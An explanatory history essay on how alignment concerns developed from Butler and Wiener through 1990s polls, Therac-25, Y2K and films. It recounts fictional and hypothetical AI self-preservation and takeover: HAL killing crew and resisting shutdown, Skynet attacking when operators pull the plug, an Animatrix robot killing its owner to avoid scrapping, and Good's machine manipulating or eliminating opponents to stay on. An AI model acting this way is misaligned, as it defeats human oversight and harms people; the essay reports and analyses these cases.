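# What people in the 1990s expected of computers that might work against them, and how the alignment problem became a concern

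## What had been said before 1990 about machines that harm the people they serve?

The alignment problem is the problem of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system pursue what people intend, rather than something else that its instructions or training happen to favour. The name came into use long after people first described the problem. During the 1990s, when most people knew the idea of machines turning on their makers from films and novels, a few researchers, futurists and writers on internet mailing lists began to treat the problem as a practical question. They could build on a good deal of earlier writing, because novelists, mathematicians and computer scientists had been describing machines that harm their owners for more than a century.

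A computer can work against people in four ways, which older writings often fail to distinguish. The simplest is error, where the computer doesn't do what its programmer meant it to do, as when a fault in a billing program bills a customer for a million dollars. The second is a misstated goal, where the computer does exactly what it was told to do, but that isn't what anyone wanted. For example, a route planner told to find the shortest way sends a lorry down a farm track. The third is divided loyalty, where the software works well but for someone else, such as its seller or the user's employer. A travel website does this when it puts the hotels that pay it the largest commission at the top of its list. Finally, a machine might have aims of its own that nobody gave it. Nobody in 1990 could point to a real case of this, but an imaginary one would be a household robot that hides its off switch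 because it has developed a goal of staying on.

Errors and misstated goals call for different remedies. Testing catches many errors but does much less against a misstated goal, because the program will pass every test its designer thought to write.

### Butler, Čapek, Asimov and Williamson

In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", that applied the new theory of evolution to machinery. Butler argued that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. Because each improvement is useful, he expected people to keep making machines stronger and better at regulating themselves, until the machines held "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He thought the machines would then treat people kindly, roughly as people treat horses and dogs, since they would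 need people to feed them, repair them and build their successors.

Butler ends the letter by calling for every machine to be destroyed immediately, and adds that if this is impossible, the servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant any of this, since the letter includes a joke about the courtship of steam engines. Later writers cite it as the first warning of a machine takeover, which would place it under "aims of its own". That is the closest of the four harms, but the fit is poor because Butler's machines want nothing, and people lose control by making one sensible purchase after another.

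The Czech writer Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", is about a revolt. A company manufactures artificial workers and sells them around the world. One of its scientists alters them to make them more like people, and they come to resent their masters and kill everyone except one builder. The play is a clear example of machines with aims of their own, since no customer asked for robots that hate. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey of stories about computers, repeats another critic's explanation of the play's appeal, the fear that Man may "create a force which is too great for him to control". The survey also found that revolt stopped being a major theme when the machine was a computer, perhaps because computers do not usually move about.

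Isaac Asimov, an American writer of science fiction, disliked the revolt plot and wrote about robots as engineered products with safeguards built in. The story "Runaround" (1942) set out the safeguards as Three Laws of Robotics:

1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey the orders that human beings give it, unless obeying would break the First Law.
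3. A robot must keep itself from being damaged or destroyed, unless doing so would break either of the first two laws.

Asimov's stories are mostly about how the laws go wrong, though people often cite the laws as a proposal for keeping robots safe. In "Runaround" two men on Mercury send a robot to fetch selenium, without which they will die. They give the order casually, so the Second Law pulls the robot only weakly toward the selenium pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers had strengthened the Third Law, which pushes it away from danger near the pool. At a certain distance the two laws balance, and the robot circles the pool until one of the men puts himself in danger, which triggers the First Law. Every part works as its makers designed it, so this is a case of a misstated goal. The laws also allow for divided loyalty, because a robot must obey "human beings" and Asimov did not specify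 whose orders take priority when two people disagree.

In Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor builds robots under a well-meant Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". The robots forbid people to drive because driving is dangerous, and they take over the workshop and the kitchen because tools are sharp. They also count unhappiness as a harm, and cure those who resist with brain surgery. In practice, the duty to guard people overrides the duty to obey them. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, treats the story as the first to show that human values are too complex and too fragile for a short rule to capture. It is the clearest case of a misstated goal among the stories described here, because the robots never malfunction or rebel.

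### Turing, Wiener and Good

Scientists took up the question after the first electronic computers were built. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, the mathematician Alan Turing pointed out that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. They would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and at some stage people should expect them to take control, as in *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler had included his argument about machines. Another of Turing's texts from that year, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), raises the possibility of keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Even then, Turing thought, people would feel greatly humbled as a species. The harm would presumably come from machines having aims of their own, but Turing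 did not say what those aims would be or explain why machines with greater ability would take control.

Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) explained the mechanism in much more detail. He had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he argued against the popular belief that only what people have put into a machine can come out of it, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course.

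The counterexample was a program that played checkers (draughts). It gave numerical weights to features of the board and adjusted them by going back over the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat its own programmer. Wiener concluded that the designer of a learning machine no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its decisions. The machine also works faster than people can follow, so their criticism may arrive long after it could have helped. A switch is therefore not enough, because the operator also needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because they get no signal about the position of their body.

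None of this does damage as long as the machine pursues what people want, so Wiener turned to the purposes people give machines. He warned that an owner who programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity may be bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. He also cited W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

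Wiener's most serious example was nuclear war. Nobody can train a machine on real nuclear wars, so a learning machine that controls the weapons would have to learn from a war game. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that if a machine is too fast for people to interfere with once it has started, they must first make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

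That statement of the alignment problem is as good as any from before 1990, and it concerns a misstated goal. Wiener also touched on the possibility of a machine having its own aims, in a passage about slavery. Owners want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and Wiener supposed that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans had ended up controlling their masters. The passage is short and relies only on this analogy.

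Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. He argued that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from the occasional malfunction. This is a decent answer to the passage about slaves, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, whose owner gets exactly what they put in. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, recorded the same view as a cliché of computing conferences. People there liked to say that a computer does only what its programmers tell it, "except when it goes wrong", which implies that only errors can cause harm.

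Irving John Good was a British statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), which grew out of a lecture at IBM, Good argued that once someone had built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps 100 million dollars, its owners would use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, in which machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. It would end either in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". Good also expected little warning. Probably no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was close to a critical size, and then a great many excellent ones would appear almost at once. Good therefore favoured work on simulating intelligence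 with ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

Good argued in the 1962 essay that a machine can have an aim even if it feels neither pleasure nor pain, because a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive and the behaviour is what counts. He added that machines might turn out to feel pleasure and pain. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978, and recommended that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations.

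I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the version of his argument that later writers quote, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

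Good's plan depends on that proviso. He proposed to build the machine first and then ask it how to control it, which works only if the machine is already willing to help. He recognized that the outcome could be good or bad. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, valued the machine at a million times as much, and remarked that "the sign is uncertain".

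Good rejected Turing's idea of cutting the power in *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), in a passage that Muehlhauser reprints. He argued that the machine could recommend its own operators, choosing older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and advise paying them well. Later it could replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that we must "keep our eye on the 'motivation' of the machines", as we do with politicians.

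In his earlier papers Good worried mainly about the goal that people give the machine, but in this one he described a machine with aims of its own. He did not explain why a machine would mind being switched off. In 1966 the British writer C. Maxwell Cade, whom Muehlhauser also quotes, described a similar outcome without a scheming machine. He made the same argument as Butler but added an arms race between nations. Cade argued that a government gets worse advice if it restricts what its machine may know, and in effect hands over the country if it restricts nothing, but that competition pushes every nation towards restricting nothing.

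### Minsky, Waldrop and the AI winter

By the 1980s the warning had reached Marvin Minsky, a founder of the AI laboratory at MIT and one of the best-known figures in AI. He had long expected machines to pass human intelligence. *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on where computers were heading, quotes him as saying it was unreasonable to think that machines would come close to human level and then stop. In the essay, he also left open whether people could keep some control of them, "assuming that we would want to".

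The more careful treatment is Minsky's afterword to *True Names*, a short novel by Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 wrote the best-known essay on the technological singularity. In the "Society of Mind" version of the afterword, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs line by line. They would express what they wanted in words, gestures or examples, and "intention-understanding programs" would write the code. Minsky saw three risks in this.

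The first risk is that a servant will misread the goal it is given, as in "The Monkey's Paw", which Minsky cites, as Wiener had. The more freedom people give it to choose the means, the more ways it can misread the goal, and they may notice too late to turn back.

The second risk goes further than Wiener did. Minsky thought that people do not have pure and unmixed wishes that they merely struggle to put into words, though they like to believe they do. A revised text, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, puts it more bluntly: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." If that is right, even a perfectly obedient machine will have a misstated goal, because no correct statement of the goal exists.

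The third risk, which Minsky called the ultimate one, arises when people build goal-achieving programs that make themselves more and more powerful. He thought people would be tempted to do this partly out of laziness, to avoid having to work out what they want. He asked who, offered three wishes by a genie, would not first wish to be told what they want most. With machines that powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for them to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples all come from fiction, including Williamson's robots and HAL, the ship's computer in *2001*. This risk lies between a misstated goal and a machine with aims of its own, because the machine starts with a purpose somebody gave it but a small design error leaves it with priorities nobody chose.

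Three years later the science journalist M. Mitchell Waldrop named the subject "machine ethics". In "A Question of Responsibility", published in *AI Magazine* in 1987, Waldrop argued that intelligent machines will embody values and purposes whether or not their programmers intend it. Waldrop concluded that people should think explicitly about what those values are, and might need "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in the spirit of Asimov's laws. This too concerns a misstated goal, in this case because nobody states the goal and the machine acquires it by default.

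Waldrop's argument leads to the question of whose values a program will embody, which little of the literature before 1990 addresses. The writers discussed here mostly imagined a machine in conflict with its owner or with all of humanity. They rarely considered a machine whose loyalty was divided between its owner and a third party.

In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years to develop, multiplied or divided by one and a half. The latest date in that range was 1989. By then the field was in a slump that researchers call the AI winter. Companies had spent heavily in the early 1980s on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. Some paid for themselves, but many were expensive to update and failed on cases slightly outside their rules. The market for the specialised computers that ran them collapsed in 1987,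 and the Pentagon's research agency, long a main funder of American AI, cut its support at about the same time.

The mathematician Jacob Schwartz, the official responsible for those cuts, had a low opinion of what AI had achieved. Yet he wrote in 1987 that if people could create artificial intelligence at all, the first successes might quickly lead to machines far beyond human ability. So a person could accept Good's whole argument and still see no reason to act on it, because the first step looked so far off.

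Some people in the field had publicly worried about their work. *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* (Powell, 2023), a history of how machine-intelligence researchers of the 1970s saw their social responsibility, describes them as sometimes acting as "discontents". It cites a 1971 paper by Richard Gregory on the social implications of intelligent machines. But no research group was devoted to controlling such machines. In 1970, Good proposed an association to deal with the dangers and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980, but nobody had founded the association by 1990.

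## What harm did the public of the 1990s expect from computers?

Most people in the 1990s expected computers to make their lives better. Their worries were mainly about computer errors, lost jobs and who could see their personal records. Some people also found computers uncanny, a reaction recorded in surveys since the 1960s. Very few seem to have expected a machine with aims of its own. The evidence for this last point is fairly weak, partly because the most detailed American survey of the decade's hopes and fears had no question about it.

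### Useful tools and "awesome thinking machines"

In 1963 Robert Lee surveyed American adults about computers, and he published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970. The answers clustered around two beliefs: that computers are beneficial tools, and that they are "awesome thinking machines". *ENIAC* (Martin, 1995) lists statements that express the second belief, including that "there is no limit to what these machines can do" and that electronic brains are "kind of strange and frightening".

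Lee found that the two beliefs were largely independent, so a person could be glad that a computer handled the payroll and still find it creepy. But someone can find a machine frightening without thinking it wants anything. None of the five statements Martin quotes is about a computer disobeying or harming people.

Later surveys found more ordinary complaints. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) ran a national poll with *Time* magazine in which 54% agreed that computers dehumanise society by treating everyone as a number. Four years later Ahl (1976), in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, put similar questions to 843 people in the United States and Germany for the magazine *Creative Computing*. Only 37% of the adults in Ahl's survey agreed that computers dehumanise, although 92% thought nobody could escape their influence. Nearly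 three quarters called the computer a tool like a hammer or lathe. The fall from 54% to 37% probably overstates the change in opinion, because a third of Ahl's respondents had training or experience with computers and some weren't American.

Australians were gloomier. *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (Morrison, 1983) found much concern about unemployment and dehumanisation, and also "disquiet over the control computers could exercise over their lives". This disquiet could have been fear of a machine takeover, but it may just as well have been about banks, employers and government offices that used computers to make decisions about people.

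Americans had a similar worry about their records. *US weighs computers*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported a Louis Harris poll in which 60% of respondents thought computers had improved the quality of life, but slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy. In the same poll, 80% thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly. This worry is close to one about divided loyalty, since a credit bureau's computer may work well for the bureau but badly for the people in its files.

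Martin reports that a 1991 survey by Turnipseed and Burns found that a significant number of people still believed in the "awesome thinking machine". Martin blames this belief on press coverage of ENIAC, an early electronic computer that the US Army unveiled in February 1946. Headline writers called it a "magic brain" and a "robot brain", and one newspaper called it "a mathematical Frankenstein", while its inventors protested that it only did arithmetic.

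The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. Martin analysed 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles, mostly by their headlines, and nobody had surveyed the public before and after the articles appeared. Martin's summary of the later surveys also gives no percentages, so it doesn't show whether the belief was growing or fading by 1991.

### Therac-25 and the Year 2000 bug

The best-documented case of a computer seriously hurting people resulted from error. In July 1993 the computer scientists Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, about a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987 the machine gave massive overdoses to six patients, several of whom died of their injuries.

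The Therac-25 could treat a patient with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target. In Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, then moved the cursor back and changed it to "e" for electrons. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software missed any change completed within that time. The screen showed the corrected prescription, but the machine fired the strong beam with no target in the way. It then displayed "Malfunction 54". The operator was used to harmless faults and pressed the key to proceed, which gave the patient a second dose.

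An older model, the Therac-20, had a similar software fault, but hardware interlocks stopped it from hurting anyone. The manufacturer left those interlocks out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. The Tyler fault appeared only when an operator edited the treatment data quickly, so a tester working slowly and carefully could easily miss it. Leveson and Turner concluded that fixing individual bugs would not make such a system safe, and that engineers should design it so that a single software error can't kill anyone.

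Software engineers still study the case, but there is little sign that it shaped public opinion. The public did worry about the Year 2000 bug. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900, which could cause errors in any calculation that used dates. In June 1998, according to Gallup's *Most Americans Calm And Collected* (1998), 48% of Americans expected major problems, though only 20% expected them in their own lives.

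Concern then fell as publicity grew. Gallup (1999) found that 34% expected major problems in December 1998 and only 7% in mid-December 1999. (The June 1998 question had not offered "no problems at all" as an answer, so it isn't strictly comparable.) People were more worried when Gallup asked about particular systems:

| System that Americans thought likely to fail | December 1998 | December 1999 |
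|---|---|---|
| Banking and accounting | 63% | 34% |
| Air traffic control | 46% | 27% |
| Food and retail distribution | 37% | 25% |
| Emergency services | 36% | 22% |
| Hospital equipment and services | 33% | 20% |
| Nuclear power and defence | 30% | 15% |

Poll answers about the Y2K bug depended heavily on the wording of the question. Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000) reports that on 28 December 1999, 37% of respondents called major problems in the United States at least somewhat likely. That was about five times the share who had said two weeks earlier that the bug would cause major problems. Even then, more people (61%) expected a terrorist attack over the New Year.

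Very little went wrong when 2000 arrived. In UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000), federal officials reported only small faults that staff had quickly repaired. John Koskinen, who led the government's preparations, said that without the repair work the systems in telecommunications and finance "would simply have not functioned". In CBS News's *Poll: Americans OK With Y2K*, 63% credited the time and effort spent on repairs for how little went wrong, and 32% thought the problems had never been serious.

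Some evidence supports the minority view. Seventy per cent of Gallup's respondents had expected major problems in other countries, many of which had prepared less, and Gallup noted that the problems hadn't appeared there either. This suggests some of the warnings were exaggerated. It doesn't show that the American repairs were unnecessary, because countries differed in how much they relied on computers and could use software that others had already fixed.

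### AI in the New York Times

Newspapers are another source on what people expected, and they cover the whole decade. Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and collected more than 8,000. They paid three crowd workers to read each paragraph, rate how optimistic it was about AI, and mark which of the listed hopes and concerns it expressed.

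AI coverage fell after the AI winter began and reached its lowest level in 1995. Over the thirty years that Fast and Horvitz studied, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The association between AI and science fiction peaked in the early 1990s, around the time of *Terminator 2*. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in the whole period, fewer than eight a year. The yearly number was probably lower in the 1990s, since both the amount of AI coverage and the share of it that mentioned loss of control rose sharply later.

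The count of 231 is rough, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. When they tested this rule on military uses of AI, 81% of the labels were right. Requiring two votes removed all the false labels but also lost 41% of the true ones. If the 81% figure held for loss of control, about 44 of the 231 mentions would be mistakes. The true error rate could well be higher, because a mention of a robot soldier is easier to recognise than a mention of losing control. The test also couldn't find paragraphs that all three workers had missed, because it covered only those that at least one worker had marked.

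A larger problem is using one newspaper to measure public opinion. Journalists and editors at the *Times* chose what to print, and their readers may have believed something else. Fast and Horvitz checked their loss-of-control trend against Reddit posts, but only for 2010 to 2015. Some of the drop in coverage may also reflect a change of vocabulary, because many researchers avoided the name "artificial intelligence" after the AI winter. The search would also have missed any article about a dangerous computer that used none of the three terms.

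The biggest AI story of the decade was the May 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½, having lost to him the year before. *Newsweek* put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand". The *Times* reported that pundits were calling the rematch "another milestone in the inexorable advance of artificial intelligence". Fast and Horvitz found that chess was among the subjects most closely tied to AI in the late 1990s.

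Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second but could only play chess, yet it struck people as an awesome thinking machine. Kasparov wrote after the 1996 match that he had sensed "a new kind of intelligence across the table", and in 1997 he suspected that a human player was secretly helping it. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, later told the writer Nate Silver that a puzzling move in the first game of the rematch came from a bug that made the program choose at random. According to Silver, Kasparov's team took the move as a sign of deep calculation.

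Commentators on the chess match were troubled by the loss of human standing, much as Turing had predicted in 1951. A chess program gave them little reason to fear anything more.

### The question that Pew did not ask

Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role* (1999) gives the fullest account of what Americans expected. Pew interviewed 1,546 adults between 6 April and 6 May 1999. Eighty-nine per cent thought science and technology would play a major role in making life better, up from 77% in 1996. Pew's *1999 Millennium Survey* (1999), which gives the full questionnaire, reports that 87% called the invention of the computer a change for the better and 8% a change for the worse. For television, the figures were 73% and 21%.

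People had more doubts about depending on technology. Fifty-five per cent said growing reliance on it was good because it made life easier, while 39% said it was bad because people would become too dependent and life too complicated. According to Pew Research Center's *A Future Full of Promise*, 73% of people with incomes of at least $75,000 approved of this reliance, compared with 46% of those with $20,000 or less. Thirty-five per cent of all respondents called the pace of technological change a major threat to the country.

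None of these questions was about machines acting against people. Pew read out 25 things that might happen in the next 50 years and asked how likely each one was. Of the people surveyed, 44% expected the return of Jesus Christ, 31% expected an asteroid to hit the earth and 27% expected contact with alien life. The list had no item about computers, robots or artificial intelligence, so the survey can't show how many Americans expected a machine takeover. It does suggest that the people who wrote the questions weren't thinking about one.

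Pew asked the 394 people who felt worried about the year 2000 to explain why in their own words. The most common answer, at 43%, was the Year 2000 bug. Only 3%, or about a dozen people, said that technology was growing too fast or running our lives. But Pew had asked about the coming year, so anyone who expected trouble from machines decades later had no particular reason to mention it.

Pollsters now ask directly about human control of AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research in which eight in ten American adults wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect workers, so the old worry about jobs remains. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and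 Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

Pollsters asked how important control of AI is, and few people would call it unimportant, so the answers don't show that eight in ten Americans expect to lose control. There is also no matching figure from 1999. Still, pollsters and politicians now treat the risk as an ordinary public issue. Ortutay and Sanders describe it as "once the stuff of science fiction", which is where most people in the 1990s would have come across it.

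## What did The Matrix and other films show, and what effect did they have?

Hollywood made plenty of films about dangerous computers in the 1990s, but in most of them the danger came from people. In *Hackers* (1995), teenagers who break into computers for fun take on a corporation's crooked security chief. In *The Net* (1995), cyberterrorists hunt a systems analyst and erase her identity. Even in *Ghost in the Machine* (1993), the killer that takes over the computer networks is the mind of a dead serial killer. Jake Pitre remarks in Reactor's *Looking Back on the ’90s Films That Tackled Our Anxieties* (2026) that *The Net* treats the internet as a tool that anyone could use for good or ill. That is close to what people were telling pollsters about privacy and personal records.

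In the films that people still bring up in arguments about AI, by contrast, the computer itself takes part in the conflict. The best known are *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), *Terminator 2* (1991) and *The Matrix* (1999). People often mention them together, although they show different harms.

### HAL, Skynet and the machines of The Matrix

In Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, a computer called HAL 9000 runs a spaceship. HAL warns that a part of the antenna is about to fail. The two astronauts who are awake remove the part, find nothing wrong with it, and discuss disconnecting HAL where it can't hear them. HAL reads their lips through a window. It kills one of them during a spacewalk, switches off the life support of three colleagues in hibernation, and refuses to let the last man, Dave Bowman, back into the ship. "This mission is too important for me to allow you to jeopardize it," HAL tells him.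 Bowman gets in anyway and shuts HAL down.

The film explains very little of this. A recorded message at the end reveals that HAL knew the real purpose of the mission and the two astronauts did not. Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, explained more in his novels. In the 1968 novel, he attributed HAL's actions to a conflict between telling the truth and concealing it. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts how a scientist in *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982) diagnoses a "Hofstadter-Möbius loop", an invented condition in which a computer receives contradictory orders. HAL had to be open with the crew while keeping a secret from them, and if they were dead it would have nobody left to deceive.

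In Clarke's account, HAL fails because its goal was misstated, much like the robot that circles the selenium pool in Asimov's "Runaround". Someone who has seen only the film could reasonably disagree, because the false alarm about the antenna looks like an error, and HAL's pleading as Bowman disconnects it looks like a wish to go on living, a goal it was never given. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary on AI policy, presents HAL as the machine that obeys too well and Skynet as the one that rebels. This is a fair description of HAL as Clarke explains it, but it is less convincing for Kubrick's film.

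Skynet is much easier to classify, as a machine with aims of its own. In *Terminator 2*, the American government puts it in charge of strategic weapons and removes human decisions from the process. Skynet learns very fast and becomes self-aware. Its operators panic and try to pull the plug, the remedy Turing had suggested in 1951. Skynet then fires its missiles at Russia because it expects the Russian counterattack to kill its enemies at home. Three billion people die, and the survivors fight a war against the machines. As in Good's 1970 paper, nobody explains why the machine minds being switched off.

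*Terminator 2* also has a short, comic example of a misstated goal. The heroes have a captured Terminator, a killer robot reprogrammed to obey a boy called John Connor. John makes it swear not to kill anyone. At the next gate, it shoots the guard in the legs. When John protests, it says the man will live.

*The Matrix*, which the Wachowskis wrote and directed, begins long after the people have lost. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Matrix, The* sets out the premise: a hacker called Neo learns that his life has taken place inside a simulation of 1999. In reality it is about two centuries later, and a global machine intelligence keeps people in captivity and farms them as living batteries. Morpheus, the rebel who wakes Neo, admits that nobody knows who attacked first. He does know that people darkened the sky to cut the machines off from solar power, and that the machines turned to human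 bodies as a substitute. (The physics is hopeless, since a person gives off less energy than their food contains.)

Four years later, "The Second Renaissance", a two-part story in the animated anthology *The Animatrix* (2003), showed how the war began. A household robot kills its owner, who was about to have it scrapped, and tells the court that it did not want to die. The authorities order the destruction of all robots of its kind and crush the protests that follow. The surviving machines found their own country, which soon makes better goods than anyone else. Other governments blockade it, twice refuse it membership of the United Nations, and finally attack it with nuclear weapons. The machines survive the heat and radiation better than people do, and win. They have their own aims throughout, but at first they only want to stay alive, and they ask for a peaceful settlement before they fight.

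HAL and Skynet kill people who get in their way, but the machines of *The Matrix* need people alive, so they feed them and keep their minds occupied with a simulation. An early version was a paradise. The minds inside rejected it and whole "crops" died, so the machines imitated ordinary life at the end of the twentieth century instead. Of the three films, *The Matrix* comes nearest to Butler's letter of 1863, in which machines keep people much as people keep horses, although Butler's people know what has happened to them.

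The deception also makes the film partly about divided loyalty. Everyone inside the Matrix is in effect using a program that works very well but serves the machines. One of the rebels offers to betray the others if the machines will put him back in the Matrix. Nobody in the 1990s seems to have used the film to discuss software that serves its seller, but it fits that problem better than *Terminator 2* does.

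### What film-makers and researchers took from each other

Good and Minsky were among the scientists who advised Kubrick while he was preparing *2001*. Clarke's novel credits both by name with discovering, in the 1980s, a way to grow neural networks automatically, which meant that nobody would ever know in detail how an artificial brain worked. Wiener had made a similar point about the checkers program. Good's main idea, the intelligence explosion, is harder to find in the film. He published his paper on it in 1965, while Kubrick was at work, yet HAL never tries to design a more intelligent machine. When Minsky wrote about the dangers of careless design in 1984, he used HAL as one of his examples.

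*WarGames* (1983) had a more traceable effect. In KQED's summary, a high school student who thinks he is hacking a computer company challenges the Pentagon's defence network to a game of "global thermonuclear war", and nearly starts a real one because the network does not distinguish the game from an actual conflict. The writers had checked the idea with Willis Ware, a computer security specialist at the RAND Corporation. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwarfare, *Dark Territory* (2016), President Ronald Reagan watched the film in June 1983 and asked his top general whether it could really happen. The general reported that the problem was much worse than that. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers.

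The film did change policy, but the White House took from it the lesson that outsiders could break into military computers. The film also showed a machine that treats war as a game it has to win, which Wiener had worried about in 1960, and the directive did nothing about that.

The best-known link to *The Matrix* is *Out of Control* (1994), a book by Kevin Kelly, the executive editor of *Wired* magazine. It argues that engineers will have to build complex machines the way nature builds a beehive, from many simple parts with nobody in charge, and that they must give up a good deal of control to do it. The cast reportedly had to read the book, and this is true at least of Keanu Reeves, who plays Neo. In a clip from the documentary *The Matrix Revisited*, which Kelly links to in *Out of Control and The Matrix*, Reeves recounts that each actor had to read Kelly's book and two others before opening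 the script. *Matrix 'Inspirations'*, from the fan guide The Matrix 101, gives a narrower version, in which the three books went to Reeves.

The culture magazine Far Out names the other two as Jean Baudrillard's *Simulacra and Simulation* and Dylan Evans's *Introducing Evolutionary Psychology*. The second title is doubtful, because the book came out in 1999 and the Wachowskis shot the film in 1998. Someone probably remembered the subject correctly but got the title wrong.

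The reading list is good evidence that the Wachowskis thought Kelly's book mattered, but it doesn't show which parts of the film came from it. Kelly was cheerful about machines that nobody controls, and the film is not. Other influences are easier to see on screen. According to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Mamoru Oshii's animated film *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) particularly influenced *The Matrix*, which also refers openly to Baudrillard but does not explore his ideas very deeply.

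For *HAL's Legacy* (1997), the computer scientist David Stork asked specialists to compare HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with the real computers of 1997, the year HAL is built in Clarke's novel. Murray Campbell of the Deep Blue team wrote about HAL's chess, and others wrote about its speech, vision, planning and reliability. Real computers could then match HAL only at chess. None could hold a conversation as HAL did or read lips across a room.

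The chapter closest to the alignment problem was by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who asked who is to blame when HAL kills. Dennett granted that Deep Blue had beliefs and desires of a sort, but only about the chessboard, so it could not be guilty of anything. To be guilty, a machine would need beliefs about its own and other people's beliefs, and enough understanding of the world to know what its actions meant. HAL, as the film presents it, meets that standard. Dennett also considered the defence that HAL, if it believed disconnection would wreck a mission more important than anyone's life, faced the same dilemma as a person in that position.

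Dennett's question is about punishment, which an engineer might find beside the point. If Clarke's explanation is right, the trouble started when officials gave HAL two orders it couldn't reconcile, and convicting HAL wouldn't change the orders given to the next computer.

### Did films spread the concern or distort it?

The evidence that stories spread the concern is mostly that such stories are common and well known. In 2019 the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal reviewed more than 300 works about intelligent machines and sorted what they found into four hopes, each paired with a fear. For example, the hope that machines will give people power over others is paired with the fear that the machines will rise up. With Kate Coughlan, they also surveyed about 1,000 people in the United Kingdom about eight such stories. The best known was about automation, followed by the idea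 that AI would become more powerful than people. Only two of the eight, AI making life easier and AI extending life, drew more excitement than concern.

This shows that people in the 2010s knew the story of a machine takeover and disliked it. They could have learned it from films, newspapers, or scientists who had begun giving their own warnings. There is even less evidence for the 1990s. Fast and Horvitz found that the *New York Times* linked AI with science fiction most often around the time of *Terminator 2*, but this finding covers only what journalists wrote. *The Matrix* opened in the United States on 31 March 1999. Pew's survey about the next fifty years began six days later, but it had no question about hostile machines.

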